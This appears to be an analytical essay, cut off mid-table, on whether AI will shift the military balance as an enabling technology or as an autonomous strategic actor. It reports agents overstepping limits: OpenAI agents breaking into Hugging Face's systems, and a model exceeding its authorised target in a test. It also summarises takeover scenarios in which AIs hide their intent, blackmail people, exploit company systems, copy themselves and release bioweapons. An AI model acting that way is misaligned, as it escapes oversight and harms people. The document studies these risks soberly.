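# AI as an Enabling Technology or an Autonomous Strategic Actor in Military Forecasting

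## Defence analysts, AI-risk researchers and what they forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns and makes decisions in ways that imitate human intelligence. Armed forces and intelligence agencies have worked with some form of it for decades. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) sorts its present and near-term military uses into four groups: tools that collect and analyse intelligence; tools that help commanders decide, for example by modelling scenarios or attacking a draft plan as an enemy would; weapons with AI built in, including drones and potentially nuclear forces; and software for attacking or defending computer networks. Specialists disagree about how military AI will develop after that, and therefore about when it will change the balance of power between states.

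Defence analysts and AI-risk researchers try to forecast when AI will change the military balance between great powers, meaning their relative ability to win or deter a war against each other. Because this ability is relative, AI could transform how the United States and China fight without changing the balance between them, provided that both gained equally. In the strategist Thomas Schelling's classic account, deterrence means preventing an adversary from doing something by combining credible threats with assurances, so it depends on what each government believes about the other. The balance can therefore shift without a war, and a government can be wrong about whether it has shifted.

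Forecasters take two main views of AI's military role. On the enabler view, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, which keeps improving, spreads to many sectors and delivers its full benefits only when other inventions and organisations adapt to it. Its military effect comes from building it into many weapons, processes and organisations, so the date to forecast is when one great power has absorbed AI markedly better than its rival. On the actor view, advanced AI is an agent able to plan and run military campaigns, either for a state or for aims of its own, and the date to forecast is when such an agent exists and begins to act.

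### The two groups

Many defence analysts, who work in universities, think tanks and defence ministries, see AI as an enabler. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who worked on emerging-technology policy in the Pentagon under President Biden, likens AI to electricity rather than to nuclear weapons. Lonergan, who teaches international affairs at Columbia University, adopts his comparison and writes that AI is not a military capability in itself. Her essay covers only existing technology, though she thinks much of it could apply to later systems. Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, expect AI to streamline parts of military organisation, planning and logistics, but not to replace human judgment when commanders have to decide under uncertainty.

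The actor view comes mostly from AI-risk researchers, who study the risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave them the term "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, has written about the military implications with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power developing a vastly superhuman AI could create an opportunity for a disarming preventive strike. They propose "mutual assured AI malfunction", an arrangement in which each power expects its rivals to sabotage any bid for AI dominance.

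The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, which follows AI progress step by step and traces its effects on hacking, bioweapons, robotics and politics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique of such forecasts, Naam says the original version projected a "singularity" (a runaway acceleration of AI progress) fairly soon.

Defence analysts and AI-risk researchers overlap considerably, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* is the clearest example. RAND made its name in nuclear strategy and defence planning, and the centre studies how artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, would affect national security. Its staff have run hundreds of "Day After" simulations, in which policymakers, company leaders and academics practise responding to a global disruption caused by advanced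 AI. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, date the start of this work to December 2023 and say it has involved technologists, strategists, diplomats, economists and philosophers. They accept that AGI could be near, without claiming to know that it is, because the possibility is technically credible and planners who dismissed it would have no ideas ready if AGI arrived.

Their colleagues Frelinger and Mueller (2026) address both concerns in one plan in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to put avoiding strategic disaster on the path to AGI ahead of winning the race to it. They also recommend developing counters to adversaries' AI-enabled military capabilities, which is ordinary defence analysis.

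Horowitz has also worked on AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Mitre, Horowitz and colleagues collected papers on competition between the leading AI powers. Contributors include James Fearon, known for his theory of why states fight wars, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Conversely, Allan Dafoe, a founder of the academic field of AI governance, has written with the political scientist Jeffrey Ding about electricity, AI and military transformation. A person's profession is therefore a weak guide to their view of AI. An analyst can also hold both views, expecting AI to be an enabling technology for ten years and an autonomous strategic actor afterwards.

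### The levels of war

The actor view refers to campaigns, a term with a fairly exact meaning in Western military doctrine, which divides war into three levels. At the tactical level, units fight battles and engagements. At the operational level, commanders arrange many such actions, in time and space, into a campaign. At the strategic level, a government or alliance decides what the war is for and which resources go to which theatre.

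The Allied invasion of Normandy in June 1944 illustrates all three levels of war. The American Rangers who climbed the cliffs at Pointe du Hoc to put a German battery out of action were fighting at the tactical level. The invasion's planners worked at the operational level when they chose the beaches, deceived the Germans about where the Allies would land, and tried to bring in troops and supplies faster than the defenders could bring up reserves. The earlier decision by the United States and Britain to defeat Germany before Japan was strategic.

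Feedback takes longer at higher levels. The Rangers learned within hours whether their attack had worked, while the two governments waited years to learn whether their priorities were right. The levels also help to classify an AI system. A drone that steers itself onto a tank acts at the tactical level, however sophisticated its software. A strategic actor forms plans against opponents who respond to it and carries them out over a whole conflict. States are the usual example.

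### Models, agents, AGI and superintelligence

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Engineers set these by training the model: they run it on large quantities of data, compare its output with the output they want, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat the process an enormous number of times. Lonergan names three ingredients: algorithms with billions of parameters, good data, and the computing power to process them. Large language models such as GPT-4, Claude and Gemini are AI models that work mainly with text. Because engineers don't choose the individual parameters, even the developers find it hard to work out why a model produced a particular answer.

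An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions itself, whereas a language model on its own answers a question and stops. Developers usually build an agent by connecting a model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and running it in a loop. Given a goal, the model picks an action, receives the result and picks the next action until it marks the task complete or runs out of time. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists tasks of this sort, including filling in online forms, updating customer records, installing and testing software, and fixing problems that appear on the screen.

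An agent that picks its own steps can pick ones that its user never wanted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a test of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI afterwards designed a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases when OpenAI removed its production safeguards. OpenAI, which both designed and ran the test, reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

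AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, but definitions vary, and the differences affect forecasts of when it will arrive. Mitre and Predd define it as human-level or superhuman cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, another RAND publication, define it as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work, and think it plausible that such AI could emerge between 2030 and 2040 or even earlier. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that only answered questions, at an expert level on every subject, might meet Mitre and Predd's definition but would not meet OpenAI's, which requires autonomy.

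Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, reports OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI. Less than a year earlier, Negele and colleagues had pointed mainly to the 2030s. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports a softer claim, that executives think this could be the moment. *Look Before We Leap on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a Dispatch essay also carried on the website of the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank in Washington, concludes that nobody knows how to define AGI or whether it is possible. Military forecasters face the added difficulty that OpenAI and Negele and colleagues measure AGI by economic work. Evidence that an AI could do most office jobs well would not show how it would perform against an enemy general.

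Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every cognitive task. It would outperform humans in science, engineering, persuasion and military planning by the kind of margin that chess programs have had in chess for years. The essay in The Dispatch describes how AGI might lead to superintelligence. An AI at the level of human experts could improve its own algorithms, and the improved version could improve them again. This process, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, might run so fast that people noticed only afterwards. The resulting system could give its designer enormous power or escape human control entirely.

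### What AI agents can do in November 2026

The recent record of AI agents is mixed, but it explains why people take seriously the view that AI could be an autonomous strategic actor. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how often its agents complete research and engineering tasks for its staff without help. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), the estimated success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than a gain in ability. The agents handle 79% of jobs monitoring a training run unaided, but only 25% of jobs writing code for inference systems, the software that runs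 a finished model. Two days later METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, published its own measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) relays a press report of METR's results, which says the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The gains are largest where a computer can check the answer. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the top two on her organisation's capability index, real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none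 met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. All these tasks are software, research or office work, in which no enemy reacts to what the agent does.

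## AI as an enabling technology spread across many weapons and processes

Economists use the term general-purpose technologies for the few inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, that raise productivity across a whole economy rather than in one industry. In the 1990s, Paul David, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, among others, worked out what these technologies have in common and why their benefits arrive so late. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) applied the idea to war and called the result a general-purpose military transformation. The enabler view depends on whether they read the history correctly and on how closely AI resembles those earlier technologies.

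### What makes a technology general-purpose

Economists identify a general-purpose technology by three features: continual improvement, pervasive use and dependence on other inventions. The improvement must go beyond the refinement that any product gets. Engineers have improved the computer along many dimensions for decades, for example, and the gains have kept opening up new uses.

A pervasive technology must have both a wide variety of uses and a wide range of users. Almost every industry uses screws, but only to fasten things together. Computers are used in nearly every industry for many purposes, including storing records, calculating statistics and entertaining people.

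The dependence on other inventions explains the delay. Nineteenth-century factories ran on one central steam engine, which drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and changed the factory's layout to suit, which also took better machine tools and electric storage. Dynamos for industrial use appeared in the 1870s, but their full effect on manufacturing productivity did not appear until the 1920s. Computers were similarly slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that he could see them everywhere except in the productivity statistics, which economists attributed partly to the years firms spend adapting before they benefit.

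Ding and Dafoe's criteria exclude aircraft, which improved continually and combined well with other weapons but have a limited variety of uses. Other scholars do count aircraft, and Ding and Dafoe concede that the boundary is fuzzy. This matters for forecasting because whether an analyst includes a technology in the class changes when its effects should be expected.

### Horowitz's claim that AI is an enabler

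The AI researcher Andrew Ng popularised the phrase "AI is the new electricity" in a 2017 speech. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) compares AI with electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than with a weapon. Horowitz sorts technologies by what people design them to do. The telegraph connects people in different places, a missile damages a target, and a railway moves goods. Electricity has no single purpose of this kind because engineers build it into other technologies, and Horowitz puts AI in the same category. He calls AI "the ultimate enabler", although defence debates of the time sometimes made it sound like a munition.

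He describes several ways AI can serve as an enabling technology. It can steer a vehicle without a human operator. It can also interpret information. Recognising images, for example, is much the same task whether the software tags holiday photographs or picks out objects in drone video, as in the Pentagon's Project Maven. Several systems together could also help a headquarters manage a battle by making forecasts from large sets of data.

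AI used as an enabling technology is hard for rivals to observe. Any navy can watch a shipyard build an aircraft carrier, but the MQ-9 Reaper, an American armed drone flown by a remote pilot, would look the same from the outside if an algorithm flew it, because only the software would differ. Horowitz therefore expects that governments will struggle to measure each other's progress and will assume the worst.

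### Electricity and the theory of military transformation

Ding and Dafoe set out four propositions and test them on the spread of electricity through armed forces, mainly from the mid-1800s to the end of the First World War. The first is that a general-purpose technology adds to military power through a broad range of applications, many of which look minor. The French used searchlights to reveal the Prussian army during the siege of Paris in 1870–71, and in 1898 all the forts in New York harbour received dynamos to power their searchlights. Electric firing let a central director fire a ship's guns together. Russian operators jammed the radios of Japanese battleships in 1904, the first demonstration of electronic warfare. By the First World War, British radio intelligence was tracking German submarines, and one assessment ranks this as the most important single factor in the submarines' defeat.

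Many experts had expected electricity to produce a war-winning weapon. Richard Gatling, who invented the Gatling gun, imagined an electrical machine that could kill whole armies at the flip of a switch. A magazine in 1911 forecast that by 1950 waves of electricity would have replaced guns and explosives. Bradley Fiske, an inventor and naval officer who led much of the American effort to electrify the fleet, underestimated radio, writing in 1904 that it had "no military usefulness whatever". In the 1930s rumours of a German death ray led the British Air Ministry to ask the physicist Robert Watson-Watt about the idea. He thought it unlikely to work and turned to detecting aircraft by radio, which became radar. Ding and Dafoe conclude that forecasters can foresee very little of a general-purpose technology's military effects early in its life. This counts against confident predictions about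 AI weapons and equally against confidence that AI will never be more than an aid.

Electricity also had indirect military effects, through industry. Electric motors supplied slightly less than 5% of the horsepower in American manufacturing in 1899 and 55% by 1919, and electrification made mass production possible. Britain had 154 aeroplanes at the outbreak of the First World War, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Ding and Dafoe attribute such surges to cheap and plentiful electricity, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence on searchlights and radio. Many leading American electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95% of their plants had supported government needs during the war, but this doesn't show how many aircraft Britain would have built using steam. Economic historians have also disagreed about how much electricity raised productivity.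 A comparison of five industrial countries cast doubt on the gain, while later research that measured adoption by patents found one.

The third proposition is that the largest effects arrive late. Ding and Dafoe trace two electrical innovations through some services that adopted them early and others that adopted them late.

| Innovation and service | First equipped | First use in war | Widespread use |
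|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, navies | 1900 (British fleet) | 1904–05 | 1914 (Royal Navy's patchy global network) |
| Radio, air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
| Electric firing, navies | Early 1870s (Britain) | 1914–18 | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electric firing, armies | 1950s (American minigun) | 1960s, Vietnam | 1960s (10,000 miniguns bought) |

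Other figures show the same pattern. Britain did not set up a corps to maintain and repair electrical and mechanical equipment until 1942, but by May 1945 it had 158,000 officers and men. By 1960 electrical installations made up 30% of the cost of a British warship.

The apparent length of the lag depends on the starting date. The Royal Navy's patchy radio network came 26 years after Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, but only 14 years after the first sets went aboard ship. The Prussian army's efficient telegraph service helped it to mobilise and win in 1870, a year before the dynamo with which Ding and Dafoe begin their cluster of electrical inventions. One application can therefore decide a battle or a war while the wider transformation is still decades from complete. Such an early application could matter more to the military balance than the date by which the whole force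 has changed.

Ding and Dafoe infer, in their last proposition, that the advantage goes to states with a strong industrial base in the technology. Civilians have far more uses for a general-purpose technology than soldiers do, so they drive its development, and armed forces must draw on them for engineers, equipment and ideas. Ding and Dafoe compare Britain, which had a strong base in electricity, with Russia, whose electricity production per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. The Russian armed forces sponsored research, trained scientists and bought more electricity than anyone else in the country, and their electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for parts such as high-voltage transformers and could not replace them when the First World War cut off imports. At Tannenberg in 1914,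 one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Germans read the Russians' marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

Russia was also poorer than Britain and had a different military culture, and either fact might explain the gap. To check, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which were new in the same period but not general-purpose. Russia kept closer to Britain in submarines, with 18 diesel-electric boats before the war and some classes as good as any abroad. This weakens the alternative explanations but does not rule them out. The submarines ran partly on electricity, and Russia depended on Germany for their diesel-electric engines, so the comparison does not fully separate electrical from non-electrical technology. Ding and Dafoe also acknowledge that a single historical case supports only limited generalisation.

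They apply the theory to AI. The current wave began with breakthroughs in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, in the early 2010s. If AI follows electricity's timeline, its gestation could last until around the 2050s. They criticise military writers for assuming that rapid technical progress means rapid adoption, though they note some evidence that newer technologies have raised productivity sooner.

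Horowitz agrees that AI is an enabler but is less sure that industrial leaders will keep their advantage. If commercial firms drive the progress and armed forces use similar algorithms, he expects AI to spread quickly around the world and narrow the gap between countries such as the United States and China. If the most valuable military systems have no civilian counterpart, as may be true of software that coordinates a whole battle, rivals will find them hard to copy and the first country to build them could keep a lead. Ding and Dafoe reply that acquiring a technology, such as a single dynamo, does not mean an army has adopted it widely. Their argument easily distinguishes Britain from Russia, which made very little electrical equipment, but it is less helpful for the United States and China, which both have large AI industries. To compare those two, a forecaster would need to know how many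 AI engineers each can put to work on ordinary military problems, which Ding and Dafoe think matters more than star researchers. That is much harder to measure than the test scores of each country's best model.

### How the adoption lag builds up

The adoption lag is the time between a technology becoming available and armed forces using it well at scale. Armed forces first need complementary technology. Software that recognises ships, for example, needs sensors to supply images, data links to carry them and many examples to learn from. *China's AI Arsenal* (2026), a Foreign Affairs article by researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that much of the necessary data, such as classified pictures of weapons or the electromagnetic signatures of radars, is not readily available on the internet. Horowitz adds that military software needs more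 protection against jamming, hacking and deception than most civilian software.

Then the armed forces have to buy it. The CSET researchers write that American defence procurement has long moved at a "glacial pace", and that Congress put measures to reduce delays into the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, an annual law that sets defence policy. Buyers can also prefer familiar systems. The US Navy could have developed an armed, stealthy drone from the X-47B, a demonstrator able to take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. Horowitz reports that the Navy instead funded the MQ-25, a refuelling drone that supports piloted aircraft such as the F-35.

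Horowitz attributes most of the difference between winners and losers to doctrine, an armed force's agreed ideas about how to fight. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but valued it mainly for launching planes that spotted targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a mobile airfield and changed naval warfare. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. In 1940 the British, French and Germans all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together. An undated CSET essay quotes a memorandum by Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, in which he argued that technology makes a military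 revolution possible, but the revolution happens only when new concepts of operation develop and, in many cases, new organisations too.

New doctrine also takes authority away from people. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully. A captain at sea had been master of his ship, and radio would let officials on land give him orders. According to a historian whom Ding and Dafoe cite, the change took a world war, several acts of Congress and presidential orders.

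Training, the last item on the list, can delay all the others. Fiske proposed a corps of military electricians in 1890, but the United States formed one, with about a thousand engineers, only in 1898, during the war with Spain. Fiske complained that most sailors who became good at electrical work left for civilian jobs. In 1899 Congress merged the Navy's engineering corps with its line officers, on the principle that every naval officer had to be something of an engineer. Horowitz expects AI to cause a similar upheaval, requiring militaries to recruit and promote people who understand both algorithms and operations, and to compete with technology companies for them.

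Horowitz's adoption capacity theory covers these obstacles together. An innovation spreads faster when it costs little, and more slowly when it disturbs what an organisation thinks its job is or threatens the standing of its elite. The lag therefore varies widely across uses of AI. Project Maven was comparatively easy to adopt because software that sifts drone video takes no prestige away from fighter pilots, whereas swarms of cheap drones that replace piloted aircraft would. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, reports the same point from Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy. He said that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation, and compared an armed force that cannot assimilate it to a guest at a "bounteous feast" whose "jaw is wired shut".

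### How fast armed forces are fielding AI

Much of the public evidence on China comes from the writings of its officers and engineers. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., RAND, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in journals and newspapers connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The PLA calls its programme "intelligentization", the stage after mechanisation (modern weapons) and informatisation (linking those weapons through digital networks). The PLA aims to match or surpass the US military by the middle of the century.

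The research Wang and colleagues reviewed concentrates on the kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. It covers identifying radar jamming, recognising flight patterns, guiding missiles, planning routes for drone swarms and keeping data links open under interference. It also covers logistics, including automated warehouses and forecasts of how much fuel aircraft will need and when equipment will fail. These uses look much like the ones Ding and Dafoe listed for electricity.

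The PLA's actual use of AI is narrower. Wang and colleagues found reports from several regions of units using AI to manage supplies. They found no evidence of concrete applications for speeding up battlefield decisions or for groups of machines that fight together, only conceptual discussion. In January 2026, state television reported that researchers at a PLA university were testing swarm software on real drones and that one operator could control more than 200 of them. A test without jamming or enemy fire is an early stage of adoption. Wang and colleagues, whose assessment covers systems up to late 2025, also judge that automating the decision steps of the kill chain will probably require a step change in the quality of AI.

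In the RAND review of PLA literature, Wang and colleagues found little discussion of the risks that preoccupy AI-risk researchers, such as AI acting beyond human control, escalation and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. They do not know why. PLA writers may lack interest in these risks, discuss them only in classified journals, or leave them to civilians. The sample also leans towards technical journals, where an engineer writing about target tracking has no reason to discuss AI as a commander, whatever he believes about it.

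A different sample gives a more mixed picture. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a colonel in the Japanese army, surveys all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA's official newspaper published in 2023. Of these, 132 dealt with the military use of AI, and many of them warned of unmanned weapons escaping control, unintended first strikes and crises that move too fast for politicians. Although the PLA's engineers are building AI as an enabler, some of its theorists already write about it as an actor. Some expect AI to progress from advising commanders to drafting whole operational plans and finally to dominating decisions on the battlefield. One argument is that AI could surpass most commanders, after which only another AI could defeat it. Other articles in the same newspaper insist that humans will remain the decisive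 factor.

*China's AI Arsenal*, a CSET report, examines thousands of the PLA's public procurement requests from the previous three years. The requests cover unmanned combat vehicles, cyber defence, ship tracking, satellite targeting and software that supports commanders' decisions. Many set short development timelines, which allow quick and fairly cheap experiments. The report interprets the requests as a bet that small improvements to existing technology will add up, which is close to the accumulation that Ding and Dafoe describe. A request for a prototype doesn't show that any unit can fight with it, and the report notes that the PLA has limited combat experience.

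American adoption looks broadly similar in the same article. Through its Replicator Initiative, the Pentagon plans to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones. It has software for targeting and battlefield awareness (the Maven Smart System), joint operational planning (Thunderforge) and coordinating strikes in the Pacific (the Joint Fires Network). It is also still working to connect the sensors, headquarters and weapons of all the services, though linking "sensors to shooters" has been a goal since the 1991 Gulf War, according to the CSET essay that quotes Marshall. A forecaster can't tell from these programmes and plans what share of American units can use AI well. Politics can also slow adoption. By March 2026 the US government had declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk, effectively barring a leading AI developer from supporting the government.

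Evidence from both countries suggests that experiments with AI are now moving quickly but use at scale is growing slowly. The enabler view predicts this pattern, but one would also expect it in the years before a capable autonomous strategist existed, so it does little to show that none is coming.

### Does the comparison with electricity assume its conclusion?

Electricity depended on people to plan its use. Engineers redesigned the factories and officers worked out how to use radio, and the decades between the dynamo and the productivity boom reflect how long people took to do that work. The same is true of steam and, for the most part, of computers. If AI systems could do part of the adapting themselves, for example by writing the software that connects a sensor to a headquarters or by designing the training course, the old lags would be a poor guide to the lag for AI. The three marks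 of a general-purpose technology cannot settle whether AI will act as a strategist, because a technology could have all three and also be an agent. The argument that AI won't act as a strategist because it is a general-purpose technology assumes that AI will go on depending on people to adapt the world to it, which the actor view denies.

People who cite Horowitz's 2018 argument might overlook that he confined it to narrow AI, meaning systems that people design for one constrained task, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Such a system is an enabler almost by definition. He set AGI aside because experts disagreed about whether it might come fairly soon or was hundreds of years away. He said only briefly that no country was likely to gain so large a lead in it that others could not catch up. The models of 2026 no longer fit his definition of narrow AI. Pruet and colleagues note that a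 single model can now hold a conversation, write software, translate and reason about strategy. They list what it would take for AI to surpass people at devising strategy as an important open question. Ding and Dafoe say that autonomy sets some AI systems apart from electricity and that anyone applying their findings should allow for it, but they don't work out what difference it would make.

A shortage of intelligence did not cause most of the delay. The US Navy had working radios but took fifteen years to adopt them because captains did not want to be overruled. Fiske was clever, well placed and right about the need for electricians, yet he waited eight years for his corps of them. Russia's armed forces understood the value of electricity and could not get the transformers. An AI that planned campaigns brilliantly would still need sensors, ammunition, fuel and officers willing to act on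 its orders, and it would threaten the authority of far more officers than radio did. Chinese logistics researchers in the RAND review similarly argue that supply speed is a critical bottleneck for rapid, large-scale strikes, even when AI directs them.

This reply is strong for the physical and political parts of the lag and weaker for the rest. An air force that already owns remotely piloted drones might make them autonomous with a software update instead of waiting for new aircraft. War also shortens delays. It pushed the US Navy to adopt radio, and it took Britain from having 154 aircraft in service to building 30,000 a year. Nobody knows how much of a modern adoption lag consists of thinking and writing that an AI could speed up, and how much consists of factories, budgets and people's unwillingness to give up command. This uncertainty alone could leave two forecasters who agree about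 how good AI will become decades apart on when militaries will adopt it.

The reply also applies only to AI that armed forces choose to adopt. Adoption lag is the time an organisation takes to use a tool well, so it does not set a minimum time for an agent that acts without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got into Hugging Face's systems without a procurement programme, a doctrine or trained operators, although a break-in at one company is very far from a military campaign.

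## AI as an agent that plans and runs campaigns

Supporters of the actor view expect advanced AI to invent weapons, devise plans and, in some versions, carry those plans out. In Ding and Dafoe's history, engineers and officers do this work. The view developed over about a decade, from a philosopher's book on machine intelligence to a strategy paper co-written by a former chief executive of Google. Its supporters disagree about how intelligent the AI has to be and whom it would serve.

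### What the AI would do in a conflict

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one project to build machine intelligence could get far enough ahead of the others to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and thought this depended mostly on how fast the AI improved. If it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days, no rival would have time to respond, but if that took decades, several projects would probably advance together. The advantage could go to the people who controlled the AI, or to the AI itself if nobody controlled it.

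In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, who has since joined the AI company Anthropic, summarises Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers". A superintelligent AI could improve its own design, hack software across the world, manipulate people, make money quickly, think of plans that no human would, and invent weapons that are cheap to build yet strong enough to beat human armies. It would also be patient, and would not attempt any takeover that people might detect and stop.

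Karnofsky thinks that AIs could defeat humanity without superintelligence, meaning that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He imagines AIs that are about as capable as skilled people and that, for some reason, work together to overthrow humanity. In his scenario, most of them cause no trouble at first, because an early revolt would lead people to attack the few places that house most of the servers. Meanwhile, they use manipulation, blackmail or sincere promises to recruit human allies, who rent servers and buy property for them. Other AIs exploit security holes in their own company's systems so that they appear to be working for the company while they prepare. Once they have a base that nobody can switch off, the AIs earn money, research weapons such as pathogens and take over military equipment, then attack when they are strong enough to win.

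One objection is that many companies and governments would have AIs, which would keep one another in check. Karnofsky replies that this balance fails if the AIs share goals that differ from human goals and are willing to coordinate. That is true, but he assumes this coordination from the start and leaves for other essays the question of why AIs built by competing firms would share goals or trust each other. He therefore argues about what a united population of AIs could do, but does not estimate how likely one is.

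In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines a government using billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human scientist, to compress a century of progress in military technology into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had no more troops or tanks than Iraq but a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and 292 of its troops died, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 of its troops died. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves explosively. He expects the leading state to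 be able to shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, and even to destroy its nuclear weapons before it can use them, for example with millions of mouse-sized drones.

The Gulf War shows how much a technological gap of 20 to 30 years can matter against an army without nuclear weapons, but not that a year's lead in AI would open such a gap. The coalition had also built its smart bombs and trained with them before the war began. Aschenbrenner's AIs spend most of their time inventing things, so apart from the hacking, their work is closer to weapons research than to planning and running campaigns.

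*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario, based partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which AI takes on several roles. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, which is about six months behind. OpenBrain's models begin as office and coding assistants and become AI researchers. In late 2026 the Pentagon hires the company for hacking, data analysis and research, though slow procurement delays the work, much as Horowitz would expect. China's leaders pool the country's AI research, discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel the West's advantage in chips, and plan to steal OpenBrain's best model. By January 2027 OpenBrain's safety team knows that a model called Agent-2 could, if it escaped, hack into servers, copy itself onto them and evade detection, but can't tell whether it would want to. China then steals Agent-2.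 In one of the two endings, AIs on both sides arrange a sham peace between their governments and then kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, says he and his colleagues wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. He thinks spelling out a specific hypothesis is useful even if it is unlikely. The military chapters are therefore best read as one worked example of how an AI could go from research assistant to belligerent.

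*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of competition between states, and distinguishes two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also overturn the nuclear balance, perhaps because AI had found every submarine and mobile missile launcher or made missile defence work. Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up every later military innovation, and compare a state that alone possessed it to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

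Hendrycks and colleagues also describe an AI that fights for itself. Somebody might release a capable agent without safeguards, and it could then copy the methods of North Korea, which has made billions from hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It could spread copies of itself across data centres, blackmail opponents, take control of humanoid robots and use them to release a biological weapon. Armed forces could also hand over one decision after another, because a force without AI would lose to a force with it, until people no longer controlled much that mattered. The chapter on competitiveness, on the other hand, is close to Horowitz's view. It also cites Germany's use of the tank, and adds that even a complete design for missile defence might have to wait for factories to build it.

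### A state's strategist or a party with its own aims

These works contain two versions of the actor view. In one, a government decides what a war is for, and its AI works out how to win and perhaps directs the fighting. In the other, the AI has aims that no government chose. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) presented a US Senate subcommittee with a list that helps distinguish the two. He drew it from a paper he wrote with Predd.

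| Problem | What could happen | Who would cause the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | AGI suddenly gives a state a decisive capability, such as a cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back in kind | The first state to get it |
| Systemic shifts | Armed forces that adopt AGI at scale change the terms of military competition, such as whether hiding is easier than finding | The states that adapt best |
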